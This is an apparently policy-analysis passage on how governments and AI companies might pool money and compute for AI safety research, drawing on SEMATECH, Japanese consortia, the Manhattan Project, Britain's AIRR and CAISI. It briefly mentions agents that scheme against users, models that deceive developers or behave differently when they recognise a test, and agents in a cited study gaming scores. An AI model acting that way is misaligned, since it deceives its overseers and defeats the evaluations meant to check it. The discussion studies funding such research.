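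In the U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), senators asked what steps the company was taking to honour the promise or, if it would not, what share of its compute went to safety research. OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise to spend 20 per cent of its compute on safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It added that the promise had always covered safety work across the company. In the original announcement, OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, but it set the compute aside for aligning superintelligence and described its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT as separate. Under the broader reading, OpenAI could count that existing work towards the 20 per cent.

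No partner had paid OpenAI anything in return for this promise. A pooling contract could be much stricter, specifying the type of chip, the number of hours, the delivery dates, the priority of the jobs and who measures usage. It could also secure the promise of compute with a deposit, similar to the bonds Mengesha proposes that companies would forfeit if they failed to act as promised in a crisis. In the cluster that needs only four of five payments, a developer that breaks its promise saves 20 and may still get the machine, so a deposit of more than 20 would remove the temptation.

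Governments can enforce such contracts, but a company will still take its chips back if a product launch is worth more to it than the deposit. Governments also break promises, as British ministers did when they cancelled the exascale machine they later revived. Developers would have more reason to trust a government that paid its own share into a locked account at the start.

### The AI Safety Fund

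Developers have pooled small sums without a government. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropists. The philanthropic donors are Schmidt Sciences, the McGovern and Packard foundations, and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives the fund's size as more than $10 million. Its *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* gave the same figure in 2024, so the fund has probably received little new money since.

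The AI Safety Fund has made two rounds of grants. In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, about a year after the fund had called for proposals. The projects include monitors for agents that scheme against their users and tests of whether AI could help someone cause a biological disaster. The forum took over the fund after the independent Meridian Institute, which had been running it, announced in June 2025 that the institute was closing. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

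This kind of pooling is relatively easy because a grant fund doesn't need to reach a minimum total to be useful. If one company gives less than expected, the fund makes fewer grants, but the others' money still buys research. Companies can still free-ride, and the fund's small size is consistent with that. Even if the four companies had supplied the whole $10 million equally, each would have given $2.5 million. OpenAI later pledged about $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, three-quarters of the size of the entire industry fund. But OpenAI had grown much richer by then, so the government's involvement may explain little of the difference.

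Companies may also have kept the fund small because they prefer to do research themselves. A shortage of applicants is a less likely reason, since the fund chose its 11 grants from more than 100 proposals. At the average grant size, funding 100 proposals would have cost about $45 million, though some were surely weak. A government could add money and a manager that will not shut down. It could also offer more independence from the companies, whose own association now manages a fund for evaluating their models.

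### Withheld models and duplicated work

Developers can contribute money and still refuse to share their models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) found that some large laboratories restrict access because of competition and the danger of misuse. The same concerns discourage developers from giving access for joint research. A developer that opens its model to outsiders might reveal an embarrassing flaw or help a rival copy the model. It bears that risk alone, while every developer can use the findings.

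A rival's example can help overcome this reluctance. In September 2026 Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can see unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, depending on what OpenAI and the evaluators need for each assessment. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of Altman's promise.

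These agreements cover one company's models. To test a method on five developers' models, researchers would need similar terms from all five. A government could negotiate common terms and provide a secure place to work. It could also make access compulsory. Seger and colleagues doubted that developers would adopt model-sharing standards voluntarily, and suggested enforcing them through licences, fines and liability. But a legal right to inspect a model is much less useful if the engineers who built it are unwilling to explain it.

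Secrecy leads developers to duplicate each other's work, and they could avoid some of this by sharing their topics in advance. If five developers each choose one of ten problems at random, they will cover only about four different problems on average, instead of five. Mengesha warns of similar duplication and gaps in crisis planning and proposes a public registry of response plans. A registry of planned safety experiments would be cheap, and developers would have little reason to cheat, since unplanned duplication benefits none of them. They might still hide topics that reveal future products. If the government rewarded filing, they might also file plans they did not intend to carry out. The government could instead reward finished work, for example by giving public compute to companies that deposit their results.

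Less duplication would also make crowding out harder to detect. If members of a joint programme cut their own research budgets, as economists found at the American chip consortium SEMATECH, they may be free-riding or may have stopped duplicating each other's experiments.

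## Can a planner choose the right research and equipment?

Once the contributors have paid, someone has to choose the experiments and the machines to run them on. In the earlier five-developer example, a planner that wasted more than a quarter of its money did worse than a working consortium, so officials have to choose well or find people who can.

### What officials cannot know

Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central authority can gather the knowledge it would need to run an economy, because that knowledge is scattered among individuals in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or whose skills a firm could use better. Statistics cannot convey it, because compiling them requires lumping together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek's solution was to let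 the people on the spot decide, using prices to learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economise without having to know why.

Safety research involves a lot of local knowledge. An engineer at a frontier developer may have noticed that a method for monitoring agents stops working on tasks that take several hours. A doctoral student may know that scores on a popular safety test change when someone rewords the questions. Officials are unlikely to find either fact in a grant proposal. Researchers also disagree about what matters. Some worry most about models that deceive their developers, others about criminals who misuse models. A committee that compromises between them may fund a programme that none of them would have chosen.

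Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although the planner then has to choose them well. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, add that many scientific problems and many of the possible approaches to them are public knowledge. They consider this less true of applied technology, where laboratories and firms keep much of what they know to themselves. Safety research falls in between, because its theories and many of its methods are published, but the records of how frontier models fail in use belong to companies. A panel of university scientists could probably pick good topics in interpretability and still miss a failure that developers had recently noticed.

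Prices can help a planner choose equipment much more than research, because a chip-hour has a market price and a freely published safety method doesn't. Officials can learn from market prices what an experiment costs, but not what it is worth. They can still use prices inside the programme. If each team has a budget, it can decide for itself whether it needs chips or another engineer. If teams can also sell chip-hours to one another, a team whose experiment can wait will sell to one with a deadline, without officials having to work out which experiments are urgent.

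Letting a consortium decide would draw on more of the companies' knowledge, but Hayek was critical of that too. He called delegating planning to organised industries a halfway house that few people like when they see it, and equated it with monopoly.

### Paying for rival approaches

Uncertainty about which project will work is also a reason to fund several at once. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) argued that the case for doing so was strongest when the US Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes for much less than the cost of the whole system. Much of safety research meets these conditions. A trial on a small model can cost thousands of dollars, while a full-scale test can cost millions.

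Suppose a planner can choose among ten ways to detect deception in a model. Each costs $10 million to develop and has a 20 per cent chance of working, whether or not the others work. One working method is worth $200 million, and a second adds nothing. The first project is worth $40 million on average. Each further project is worth a fifth less than the one before, because it matters only if all the earlier ones fail. The seventh is worth $10.5 million and the eighth $8.4 million, so the planner should fund seven.

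If each project cost $20 million, the planner should fund only four. Scherer (2011) found in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that fewer trials are also worth running as the cost per trial rises in research where a few results are worth far more than the rest.

Seven projects give a 79 per cent chance of at least one success if the planner chooses them well. Other ways of choosing them do worse:

| Who chooses the seven projects | Chance that at least one works |
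|---|---|
| One planner, who picks seven unrelated approaches | 79% |
| Seven funders, each picking one of the ten approaches at random | 68% |
| One planner, whose seven approaches share an assumption | 49% |

The seven separate funders do worse than the careful planner because they sometimes pick the same approach, and on average they cover only about five approaches. In the probability model in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, some duplication is likewise useful under uncertainty, but competing firms may do too much of it. The registry of planned experiments suggested earlier would reduce duplication without merging budgets.

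The last row describes a planner with a blind spot. Its committee might believe, for example, that a model's internal activity always reveals its intentions, and choose seven projects that depend on this. Suppose the belief has an even chance of being right. If it is right, each project has a 40 per cent chance of working, and otherwise none works. Each project still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but they now tend to fail together. A single pool is therefore better than several funders only if it funds research that its advisers doubt.

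Having several funders also gives an unusual idea more than one chance. If each of five independent funders has a 30 per cent chance of recognising a good but unconventional proposal, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will support it. Five funders will also support more bad proposals. If each accepts a worthless proposal 5 per cent of the time, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one will fund it. That risk is acceptable for cheap pilot studies, but less so for an experiment that would occupy a whole cluster.

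A single pool is better at comparing approaches once work has begun. Nelson expected parallel work to be worthwhile when the early stages of a project greatly reduce uncertainty. In the example, the planner could spend $1 million on a pilot of each of the ten approaches, run the same tests on all of them, and spend another $9 million on each of the best three. This would cost $37 million instead of the $100 million to complete all ten. Separate funders could do the same only if they agreed on the tests and were willing to stop their own projects when someone else's did better.

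### Machines that lose value before they arrive

Planners have to predict computer prices as well as research results. Suppose a government orders a machine today for a fixed $100 million and receives it in two years. If the price of computing power falls by 30 per cent a year, an equivalent machine will cost $49 million by then. Prices may fall more slowly. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, as Heim and Anderljung estimate, prices will fall by 24 per cent a year and the equivalent machine will cost $57 million.

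Much of this loss comes from choosing the chips too early. A contract could fix the budget and the delivery date, and require the supplier to install the best chips available at delivery. With prices falling by 30 per cent a year, $100 million would then buy about twice as much computing power. Such a contract is hard to arrange because engineers have to design the power supply and cooling before they know exactly which chips will go into the building. Officials would also find it harder to compare bids. If a shortage pushed prices up, a government that had ordered early at a fixed price would get more computing power for its money.

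Governments can also rent chips by the hour or reserve them for a longer period. In this example, a chip costs $25,000 to buy, about the price of one A100 in the figures used earlier, and 50 cents an hour to run, busy or idle. Renting it costs $2.50 an hour in the first year, and the rent falls by 30 per cent each year. A customer who reserves it gets a 20 per cent discount but pays for every hour, used or not. Except for the chip's purchase and rental prices, these figures are illustrative.

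| Cost of one chip over four years | Busy all the time | Busy half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent by the hour | $55,500 | $27,700 |
| Reserve one year at a time | $44,400 | $44,400 |
| Reserve for four years at today's price | $70,100 | $70,100 |
| Buy, with immediate delivery | $42,500 | $42,500 |

Buying a chip is cheaper than renting one by the hour only if it is busy more than 77 per cent of the time. Public programmes often have uneven demand, with idle machines in August and long queues before a conference deadline. A four-year reservation is the most expensive choice despite its apparent safety, because it locks in today's price while the prices others pay fall.

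Slow procurement can cancel out the savings from owning chips instead of renting them. If each chip arrives two years after the government pays for it, renting the same number of hours over its four years of use would cost only $27,200. The government would lose about $15,300 per chip by buying instead of renting, even if no chip was ever idle. Selling the chips at the end would recover perhaps $2,900 each.

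Security and availability matter as well as cost. A developer may refuse to put a frontier model's parameters on rented machines it considers insecure, and a cloud company may have no chips to spare when researchers need them most. A sensible programme would probably own a small secure cluster, reserve enough capacity each year for its steady work, and rent the rest. It would also need people who know how to manage all three arrangements.

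### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chipmakers formed SEMATECH in 1987, after Japanese competitors had taken much of their market. Together they made up 80 per cent of the US industry (Poster, Postek and colleagues, 2022, *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*). The consortium worked on equipment and methods for making chips, and its rules barred it from selling chips. The US government contributed up to $100 million a year, about half the budget.

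The members paid the other half, according to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996). Each contributed 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, so a company with sales of $50 million paid 2 per cent and one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5 per cent. Executives at several smaller firms said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers. Members lent about 220 of the 400 technical staff, for between six months and two and a half years. Some executives thought technology spread most easily through this kind of personal contact.

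SEMATECH soon changed its plans. Between 1989 and 1990 it cut equipment purchases for its own production lines from $119 million to $45 million. In 1991 it spent about $130 million of its $233 million budget on projects with equipment makers, which could sell the results to the whole industry. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had strayed from its original aim of developing more advanced manufacturing processes. Members could leave after two years' notice, so the managers had to keep the rest satisfied.

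Irwin and Klenow compared research spending, as a share of sales, at members and non-members of SEMATECH, using a sample of 71 companies that included six members. After adjusting for each company's usual spending, its age and changes across the industry, they estimated that membership reduced research spending by about 1.4 per cent of sales. For the members in the sample, this came to $300 million a year, even counting what they paid to SEMATECH. Irwin and Klenow concluded that members had stopped duplicating each other's work and were getting the same knowledge for less. If so, the consortium was efficient but did not need a subsidy, because companies already had good reason to share such costs.

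Lower spending could also mean that the members were learning less. We would need to measure what they learned to rule this out, and Irwin and Klenow's estimates of the effect on productivity were too imprecise to help.

The $300 million figure is uncertain too. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang re-ran the analysis with the original data and found serious errors in the published tables. One result, printed as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, should have been a fall of 0.01. The corrected estimates still showed a fall of about 1.5 points when larger companies were given more weight, but almost none when all companies were weighted equally. When they added 46 companies and five years of data, their estimates ranged from a rise of about one point to a fall of more than six. They thought that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but that this was not enough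 to judge whether it deserved a subsidy.

They also pointed out that shared research can lead companies to do more research of their own. Suppose two companies each need $60 million of preliminary work before they can start on their products. If they share the work, each saves $30 million, and a product that was too expensive may become worth developing. A shared test environment for AI agents could have the same effect on private safety research, since a developer that didn't have to build the environment could afford more experiments in it.

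Most estimates of SEMATECH's benefits are from the members' point of view. Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan calculated the return to members, but not to society, on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. Intel paid about $17 million a year and believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model*, SEMATECH's strategist later claimed an annual return of 540 per cent for members, but this figure deserves little weight because he was promoting the consortium as a model for other industries. Flamm and Wang cite some evidence of wider benefits from John Horrigan, who studied share prices after SEMATECH announced technical advances and found that some companies outside the consortium seemed to gain, as did some members.

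The most convincing evidence that members valued the work is that they contributed more after federal funding ended in 1996 than they had before. They might have been willing to pay the government's share from the start, but perhaps not if the first subsidy gave each company the confidence that the others would join.

A safety consortium could not rely on this test in the same way. SEMATECH's members were the main users of its results, so their willingness to pay was a good sign that the results were useful. Developers might keep paying for safety work that improves their products and drop work that mainly protects outsiders.

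### Japan's consortia and the Fifth Generation

SEMATECH's founders were partly inspired by Japan, where the government had sponsored joint chip research in the late 1970s. Japan has organised enough of these consortia for economists to compare many of them. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that companies that frequently took part spent more on research and also got more out of it. Part of the improvement came from knowledge passing between members.

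The rise in spending contrasts with the fall that Irwin and Klenow found at SEMATECH. Both findings could be right, because a consortium can save its members money by doing work they would have done anyway, but they may spend more if it opens up new questions to investigate. A planner who looked only at research budgets could therefore mistake a useful consortium for a wasteful one, or the reverse.

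In a later paper, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara counted companies' patents in the technologies each consortium worked on, before, during and after the companies took part. Consortia did better when members could learn a lot from one another's research, and were most effective when they focused on basic research. They did somewhat worse when members competed to sell the same products, though the evidence for this was weaker. Sakakibara also built a model in which companies from different industries share more knowledge and work harder to learn from each other.

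Safety research fits most of this description. Its methods are easy for others to use, and much of it is basic research. But the frontier developers sell very similar products to the same customers. Including banks, hospitals and security companies, which use AI agents but don't build frontier models, might make members more willing to share what they know. It would also give the consortium information about failures in everyday use. However, patents are a poor measure of safety research, since researchers usually want everyone to adopt a safety method.

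Japan's Fifth Generation project was a much less successful attempt at joint research. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 as a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason. The project spent about ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million) through a central institute that borrowed engineers from the large computer makers, as SEMATECH later did. The institute based its work on logic programming, in which a programmer gives the computer facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. It also designed machines to run these programs on many processors at once.

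The engineers built working machines, but ordinary commercial computers improved so quickly that the special ones had little advantage. Few companies wanted them, and in 1992 the ministry offered the project's software to anyone for free. Meanwhile, researchers elsewhere had made progress with neural networks, the technique behind today's leading AI models, but the project's main plan did not include them. The project did train many young computer scientists.

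Both projects had government money, industrial partners and engineers on loan, so these cannot explain why SEMATECH did so much better. SEMATECH changed course within a few years, when its members found better equipment more useful than a central production line. The Fifth Generation project kept to one approach and one kind of machine for a decade. Its goal was also much more ambitious, so it might have failed under any management. But if it had tried several approaches on ordinary computers, it would have lost less when the technology changed.

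SEMATECH's members also worked on problems they already had and could try the results in their own factories. A safety programme could copy this by testing its methods on models that companies are using. Two programmes are too few to prove which features mattered, although the larger study of Japanese consortia also suggests that learning between members is important.

### The Manhattan Project analogy

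Supporters of central direction have a more famous precedent in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in about three years for roughly $2 billion. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), an article for War on the Rocks, describes how common the comparison with AI has become. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a similar programme to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Both were talking about building powerful AI, so a programme to make it safe would need a separate justification.

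The strongest part of the analogy is that the wartime project's managers did not need to know in advance which approach would work. They paid for three ways to enrich uranium as well as for reactors to make plutonium. When tests in 1944 showed that their first plutonium bomb design would not work, they switched to one that a small group was already studying. Their very large budget let them pursue several approaches at full scale, much as Nelson later recommended for the Air Force. A safety planner could do the same with small experiments, but not with many frontier training runs.

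Gibbons accepts that the nuclear comparison is useful in one respect, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that other people may use to cause harm. However, Mint calls building the bomb and developing AI polar opposites because the government controlled the bomb from the beginning. It adds that the government understood the science. A *Foreign Affairs* article, summarised by Minval Politika, similarly argues that states built nuclear weapons, while private companies are building AI faster than governments can regulate it.

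The companies therefore have much of the expertise a safety programme needs, as well as the models. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, could gather scientists at secret sites and give contractors orders in wartime. A safety planner in peacetime must attract staff with salaries and interesting work, and must ask companies for access or obtain it by law.

The goal of AI safety research is also much less clear than the goal of building an atomic bomb. The bomb's designers knew they had succeeded when a test device exploded in New Mexico in July 1945. No single test can show safety researchers that they have succeeded, because a method that controls today's models may fail on the next generation. Researchers also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A planner could set a date for finishing a computing cluster or a set of tests, but couldn't sensibly promise to make AI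 safe by 2030.

Even a narrow goal can be hard to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in ten million conversations, researchers would need about 30 million test conversations without a single failure. The result would hold only if the tests resembled real use and the model behaved the same way when it could recognise a test. Tests already existed for the ten failures in Chen and colleagues' study, but for many of the worst failures a planner would first have to pay someone to invent a test.

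This makes a crash programme a risky model for safety research as a whole. It is better suited to a few well-defined tasks, such as building a secure facility where outsiders can study frontier models. Engineers can say in advance what such a facility has to do, and anyone can check whether it does.

### Sharing out money and machine time

A planner that doesn't know which projects are best can still choose a good way to select them. Four common methods are peer review, in which other scientists judge each proposal; programme managers, who pick projects on their own authority; open queues, which run any eligible job when its turn comes; and prizes, which pay for results.

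| Method | Speed | Likely mistake | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Often several months or more | Rejecting unusual ideas | Written criteria and scores, but shared responsibility |
| Programme manager | Days or weeks | Backing a personal favourite | One named person answers for the results |
| Open queue | As soon as a machine is free | Running trivial or repeated jobs | Usage records, but no judgement of merit |
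| Prize | Quick to announce, slow to pay out | Rewarding a good score instead of a safer model | Public rules and a test that others can repeat |

Peer review makes the most use of the expert knowledge that Hayek conceded planners could have, but it is slow, which matters a great deal in AI. The industry's own AI Safety Fund took about a year to go from its call for proposals to its awards in December 2025. In a year, the price of computing may fall by a quarter or more, and developers may replace the model that an applicant wanted to study. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find because the field is small and many experts work for the companies whose models are under study.

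A programme manager can respond much faster and can back an idea a committee would reject as too strange. ARPA, the Pentagon agency that provided SEMATECH's subsidy, is well known for working this way. The method depends heavily on finding good managers, who must understand the research well and could earn more at an AI developer. Several managers with separate budgets would be safer than one, because they would be less likely to all overlook the same thing. The government could publish each manager's choices and results after two or three years and replace those whose projects had taught researchers little.

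An open queue suits small jobs, for which a careful review would cost more than the experiment. At $2.50 per chip-hour, running eight chips for a day costs $480, while having two experts review the proposal for two hours each, at $150 an hour, would cost $600. The queue still needs limits, because AI agents can now submit far more experiments than people can, and a single team could fill a public machine with automated trials. A monthly allowance of chip-hours for each team would prevent this and still let researchers decide what to run.

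With a prize, the planner needs to set a clear target but doesn't have to pick a team. In the earlier example, seven teams each spend $10 million and have a 20 per cent chance of success. If the government chooses one winner at random from the teams that succeed, each team has an 11.3 per cent chance of winning, so the prize has to be about $89 million for the teams to break even. There is a 79 per cent chance that someone wins it, so the government pays $70 million on average, the same as the cost of funding all seven projects.

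The prize therefore saves nothing on average. It moves the risk from the government to the teams, and a university group that can't afford to lose $10 million would stay out. It also gives teams a reason to improve their score without making the model safer, as some of Chen and colleagues' agents tried to do. Keeping the final test secret would help.

One programme could use different selection methods at different stages. With $50 million a year, it could start with 100 pilot projects of 40,000 chip-hours each, costing $10 million in total. Programme managers could choose these quickly and accept that most would fail. Peer reviewers could then use the pilot results to select ten projects for larger experiments, so they would spend more of their time on the most expensive work. Each experiment would use a million chip-hours, equivalent to running 114 chips for a year, and the ten would cost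 $25 million in total. The remaining $15 million could pay independent teams to repeat the most important results and fund ideas that emerged during the year.

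## Which political interests decide what the money is spent on?

Politicians decide a programme's budget, its purpose and whether it continues after an election, however well its managers select projects. Three mechanisms can pull those decisions away from safety. Small groups with a lot to gain lobby harder than large groups whose members each gain a little. Legislators defend projects that bring work to the places they represent. Donors and suppliers can capture a programme, which means steering it towards their own interests.

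### Who finds it worthwhile to lobby

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to pursue their members' shared interests. Each member gains only a little from a successful campaign, and gains it whether or not they helped. Members of a small group each have more at stake, and they notice who isn't helping. Free-riding therefore reduces both lobbying for public goods and payment for them.

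Suppose five cloud companies want a government to spend $50 million on general computing credits instead of safety experiments. If they split the sales equally and keep 40 per cent as profit, each gains $4 million. Spending $500,000 on lobbyists pays off for a company if it raises the chance of success by more than 12.5 percentage points. The programme costs each of roughly 130 million American households 38 cents, so hardly any will find out where the money went. Many people who would benefit from safer AI can't vote because they live abroad or are not yet born.

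Safety researchers are also a small group, so by Olson's logic they will press for grants in their own specialities, including some that do little to reduce risk.

Large groups do sometimes influence politics. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. Wiblin's podcast episode *The Congress that could decide AI*, which argues for slowing AI development, cites polling in which four in five Americans want safety rules even if those rules slow progress. But worries about AI and data centres include electricity bills and jobs, which politicians can respond to without funding any research. Public opinion probably has more influence on whether governments regulate AI than on which grants they fund.

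### Projects with a constituency

Linda Cohen and Roger Noll examined six large American programmes in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), including the space shuttle, a supersonic airliner and a nuclear breeder reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. In their account, a programme has few defenders in its research phase, when budgets are small and few districts benefit. Support grows once construction starts and contractors begin hiring. By the time engineers discover that the design costs too much or has no buyers, many legislators have local jobs to protect. Congress kept paying for Clinch River until 1983, by which time the government had spent more than $1 billion without finishing the reactor.

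Elections also make politicians impatient. A legislator who faces voters in two years gains more from a building site than from experiments that may take ten years to produce results. In a safety programme, this would favour buying a large computer early over hiring researchers or waiting for cheaper chips.

The budget of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, shows how much a local constituency helps. In fiscal 2026, $663 million of NIST's $1,847 million budget went to projects that individual members of Congress had requested, according to Gates and Szakal. That is 36 per cent of the total and about 60 times what they list for CAISI. NIST's own laboratory funding fell slightly that year, from $857 million to $844 million. Each requested project has a sponsor in Congress with a reason to defend it. Many of the projects may be worthwhile, and Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* notes that only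 non-profit bodies can receive the money and that members must disclose who gets it.

The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which advises small manufacturers through centres in every state, has many such defenders. The administration requested no money for it in fiscal 2027, but the House version of the budget kept all $175 million. Congress had already barred NIST from reducing the number of centres. A programme with a nationwide network is clearly hard to close, though the partnership's survival doesn't mean that it is a failure.

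CAISI has no such network, and Congress gave its funding weaker protection. In its instructions for fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, but only "up to" $10 million on expanding that work through CAISI, so NIST could have given CAISI less than $10 million without disobeying Congress.

### Britain's changes of plan

Britain's planned exascale supercomputer had local backing, but a new government still cancelled it. In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site for the £800 million machine. Labour won the election of July 2024 and dropped the project a month later, along with £500 million for AIRR, saying the Conservatives had promised money they did not have. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine. In June 2025 Labour revived the project with up to £750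 million. By the end of that month it had also committed £1 billion to expanding public computing capacity, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025).

Ministers cancelled the machine before most of the spending had begun, which fits Cohen and Noll's account. The university and its Scottish supporters had reason to keep pressing for it, but the government's growing interest in AI may have mattered more to its revival.

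The ten-month gap did not necessarily leave Britain with a worse computer. If the price of computing power falls by 24 per cent a year, £750 million spent on chips in June 2025 buys as much as £943 million would have bought in August 2024. The loss of trust is harder to measure. A research group that had hired people to use the machine would have had to pay them while they waited, and would be more cautious next time. None of this reflects hostility to safety research, since the machine is for science in general and AISI is one of its intended users.

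AISI began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then the AI Safety Institute that autumn, and has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025. Ministers said the latest name reflected a focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its remit, but AISI continued research on making models behave as intended, and launched the Alignment Project less than six months later.

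### Safety in the calls for AIRR time

On 30 June 2025 the government's Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies and research, invited university and public-sector researchers to apply for time on Isambard-AI. It listed four priority areas, none of which was safety: fundamental AI research, especially on AI with a physical body such as a robot; AI for the biosciences; AI for discovering materials; and AI for defence and national security. A team studying the inner workings of models could have applied under fundamental research, but would have had to compete with teams trying to make models more capable.

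The call was a pilot open for only a week, and according to the notice there would be other ways to apply for AIRR time. A later round for start-ups did include safety-related work. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists "trust & assurance" among its six focus areas, alongside health, scientific discovery, more efficient computing, new kinds of models, and systems with both civilian and military uses. The unit also has up to £180 million to buy new AI products from small British companies. One of its first four challenges is to find ways to manage the risks of AI agents.

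These calls suggest that Sovereign AI supports safety mainly where it helps customers adopt AI, though they do not show a steady retreat from safety. The agents challenge, for example, favours solutions that organisations can use widely and quickly. That is a reasonable aim for a unit that promotes British companies, but it leaves out research on dangers that customers don't notice. AISI covers some of that research with its own budget and its priority access to the machines. But ministers could weaken AISI and point to Sovereign AI's work on trust as a replacement.

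### The Genesis Mission

The American government is pooling resources on a far larger scale, but for a different purpose. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion for it from over 15 federal agencies, as grants, datasets and research facilities.

The 278 projects that the Department of Energy selected on the same day account for only a small part of this money. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* links them to a $293 million call for proposals, which would average about $1.1 million per project. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) states that selection does not guarantee funding.

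| Commitment | Amount | What it supports | Safety research named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies, July 2026 | More than $5 billion | AI for science in 15 or more agencies | None in 18 listed challenges |
| Department of Energy's call | $293 million | 278 selected projects | No share published |
| Companies, October 2026 | $2.4 billion | AI tools and compute credits | No share published |
| Department of Energy, second phase | $159 million | 12 projects in fields such as fusion and chip design | No share published |
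| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | Testing models and setting standards | Much of its work |

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes 18 challenges, from childhood cancer to the electricity grid. Three concern threats to the nation, and the closest to AI safety is a plan to detect biological attacks early. Early detection could limit the damage if someone misused AI to make a pathogen, but it wouldn't make the AI safer. The list also includes using AI agents to speed up the design of nuclear weapon components.

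Some of the 278 teams may still do useful safety work as part of their projects. A team that lets an agent run laboratory equipment has to stop it from damaging the equipment, and the team's methods might help others. The amount of such work can't be estimated from the published figures. If 1 per cent of the $5 billion went to safety research, that would be $50 million, or five times CAISI's annual appropriation.

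The Genesis Mission weakens the argument that safety research has to stay small because public money is scarce, although the government never presented the mission as a safety programme and curing childhood cancer is a good use of a supercomputer. The mission also shows why projects with many beneficiaries are politically attractive. The selected teams include 142 universities, 157 companies and 16 national laboratories, and each participating agency can tell its own supporters what it is contributing.

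The $5 billion is not all additional research money. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that it would come from agencies such as NSF and NASA, while total federal spending on research would fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). NSF ran the earlier American fund for safety research. If it pays for its share of the Genesis Mission by awarding fewer computer science grants, safety researchers could lose funding even as public spending on AI grows.

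### CAISI and Congress

CAISI has about $15 million for fiscal 2026, according to Transformer, slightly more than its appropriation because a federal technology fund lent it $10 million over two years. A larger problem is that officials don't have to listen to it, and more money would let it run more tests without requiring anyone to use the results. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government restricted access to the model, but the results apparently had little effect on the decision, which presidential aides and cabinet members fought over.

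In late June the House science committee voted unanimously for the bill, which would establish CAISI in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million a year and then withdrew it, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. House rules barred the committee from exceeding a ceiling set by the members who control spending. The committee also backed a permanent National AI Research Resource, which gives academic researchers access to computing power and data and received $30 million in fiscal 2026.

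Legal status would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not guarantee it a budget, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress must appropriate the money separately. The bill's $20 million is less than the $28 million the administration requested, so the White House is not the main obstacle to a modest increase.

The increase in the budget request is meant to help spread American AI abroad and secure American dominance of the market, as well as pay for testing models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers. Kratsios told an earlier hearing that CAISI should concentrate on standards that help industries adopt AI, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Good standards can make products safer, but a bigger budget with these aims might pay for little research on models that deceive their developers.

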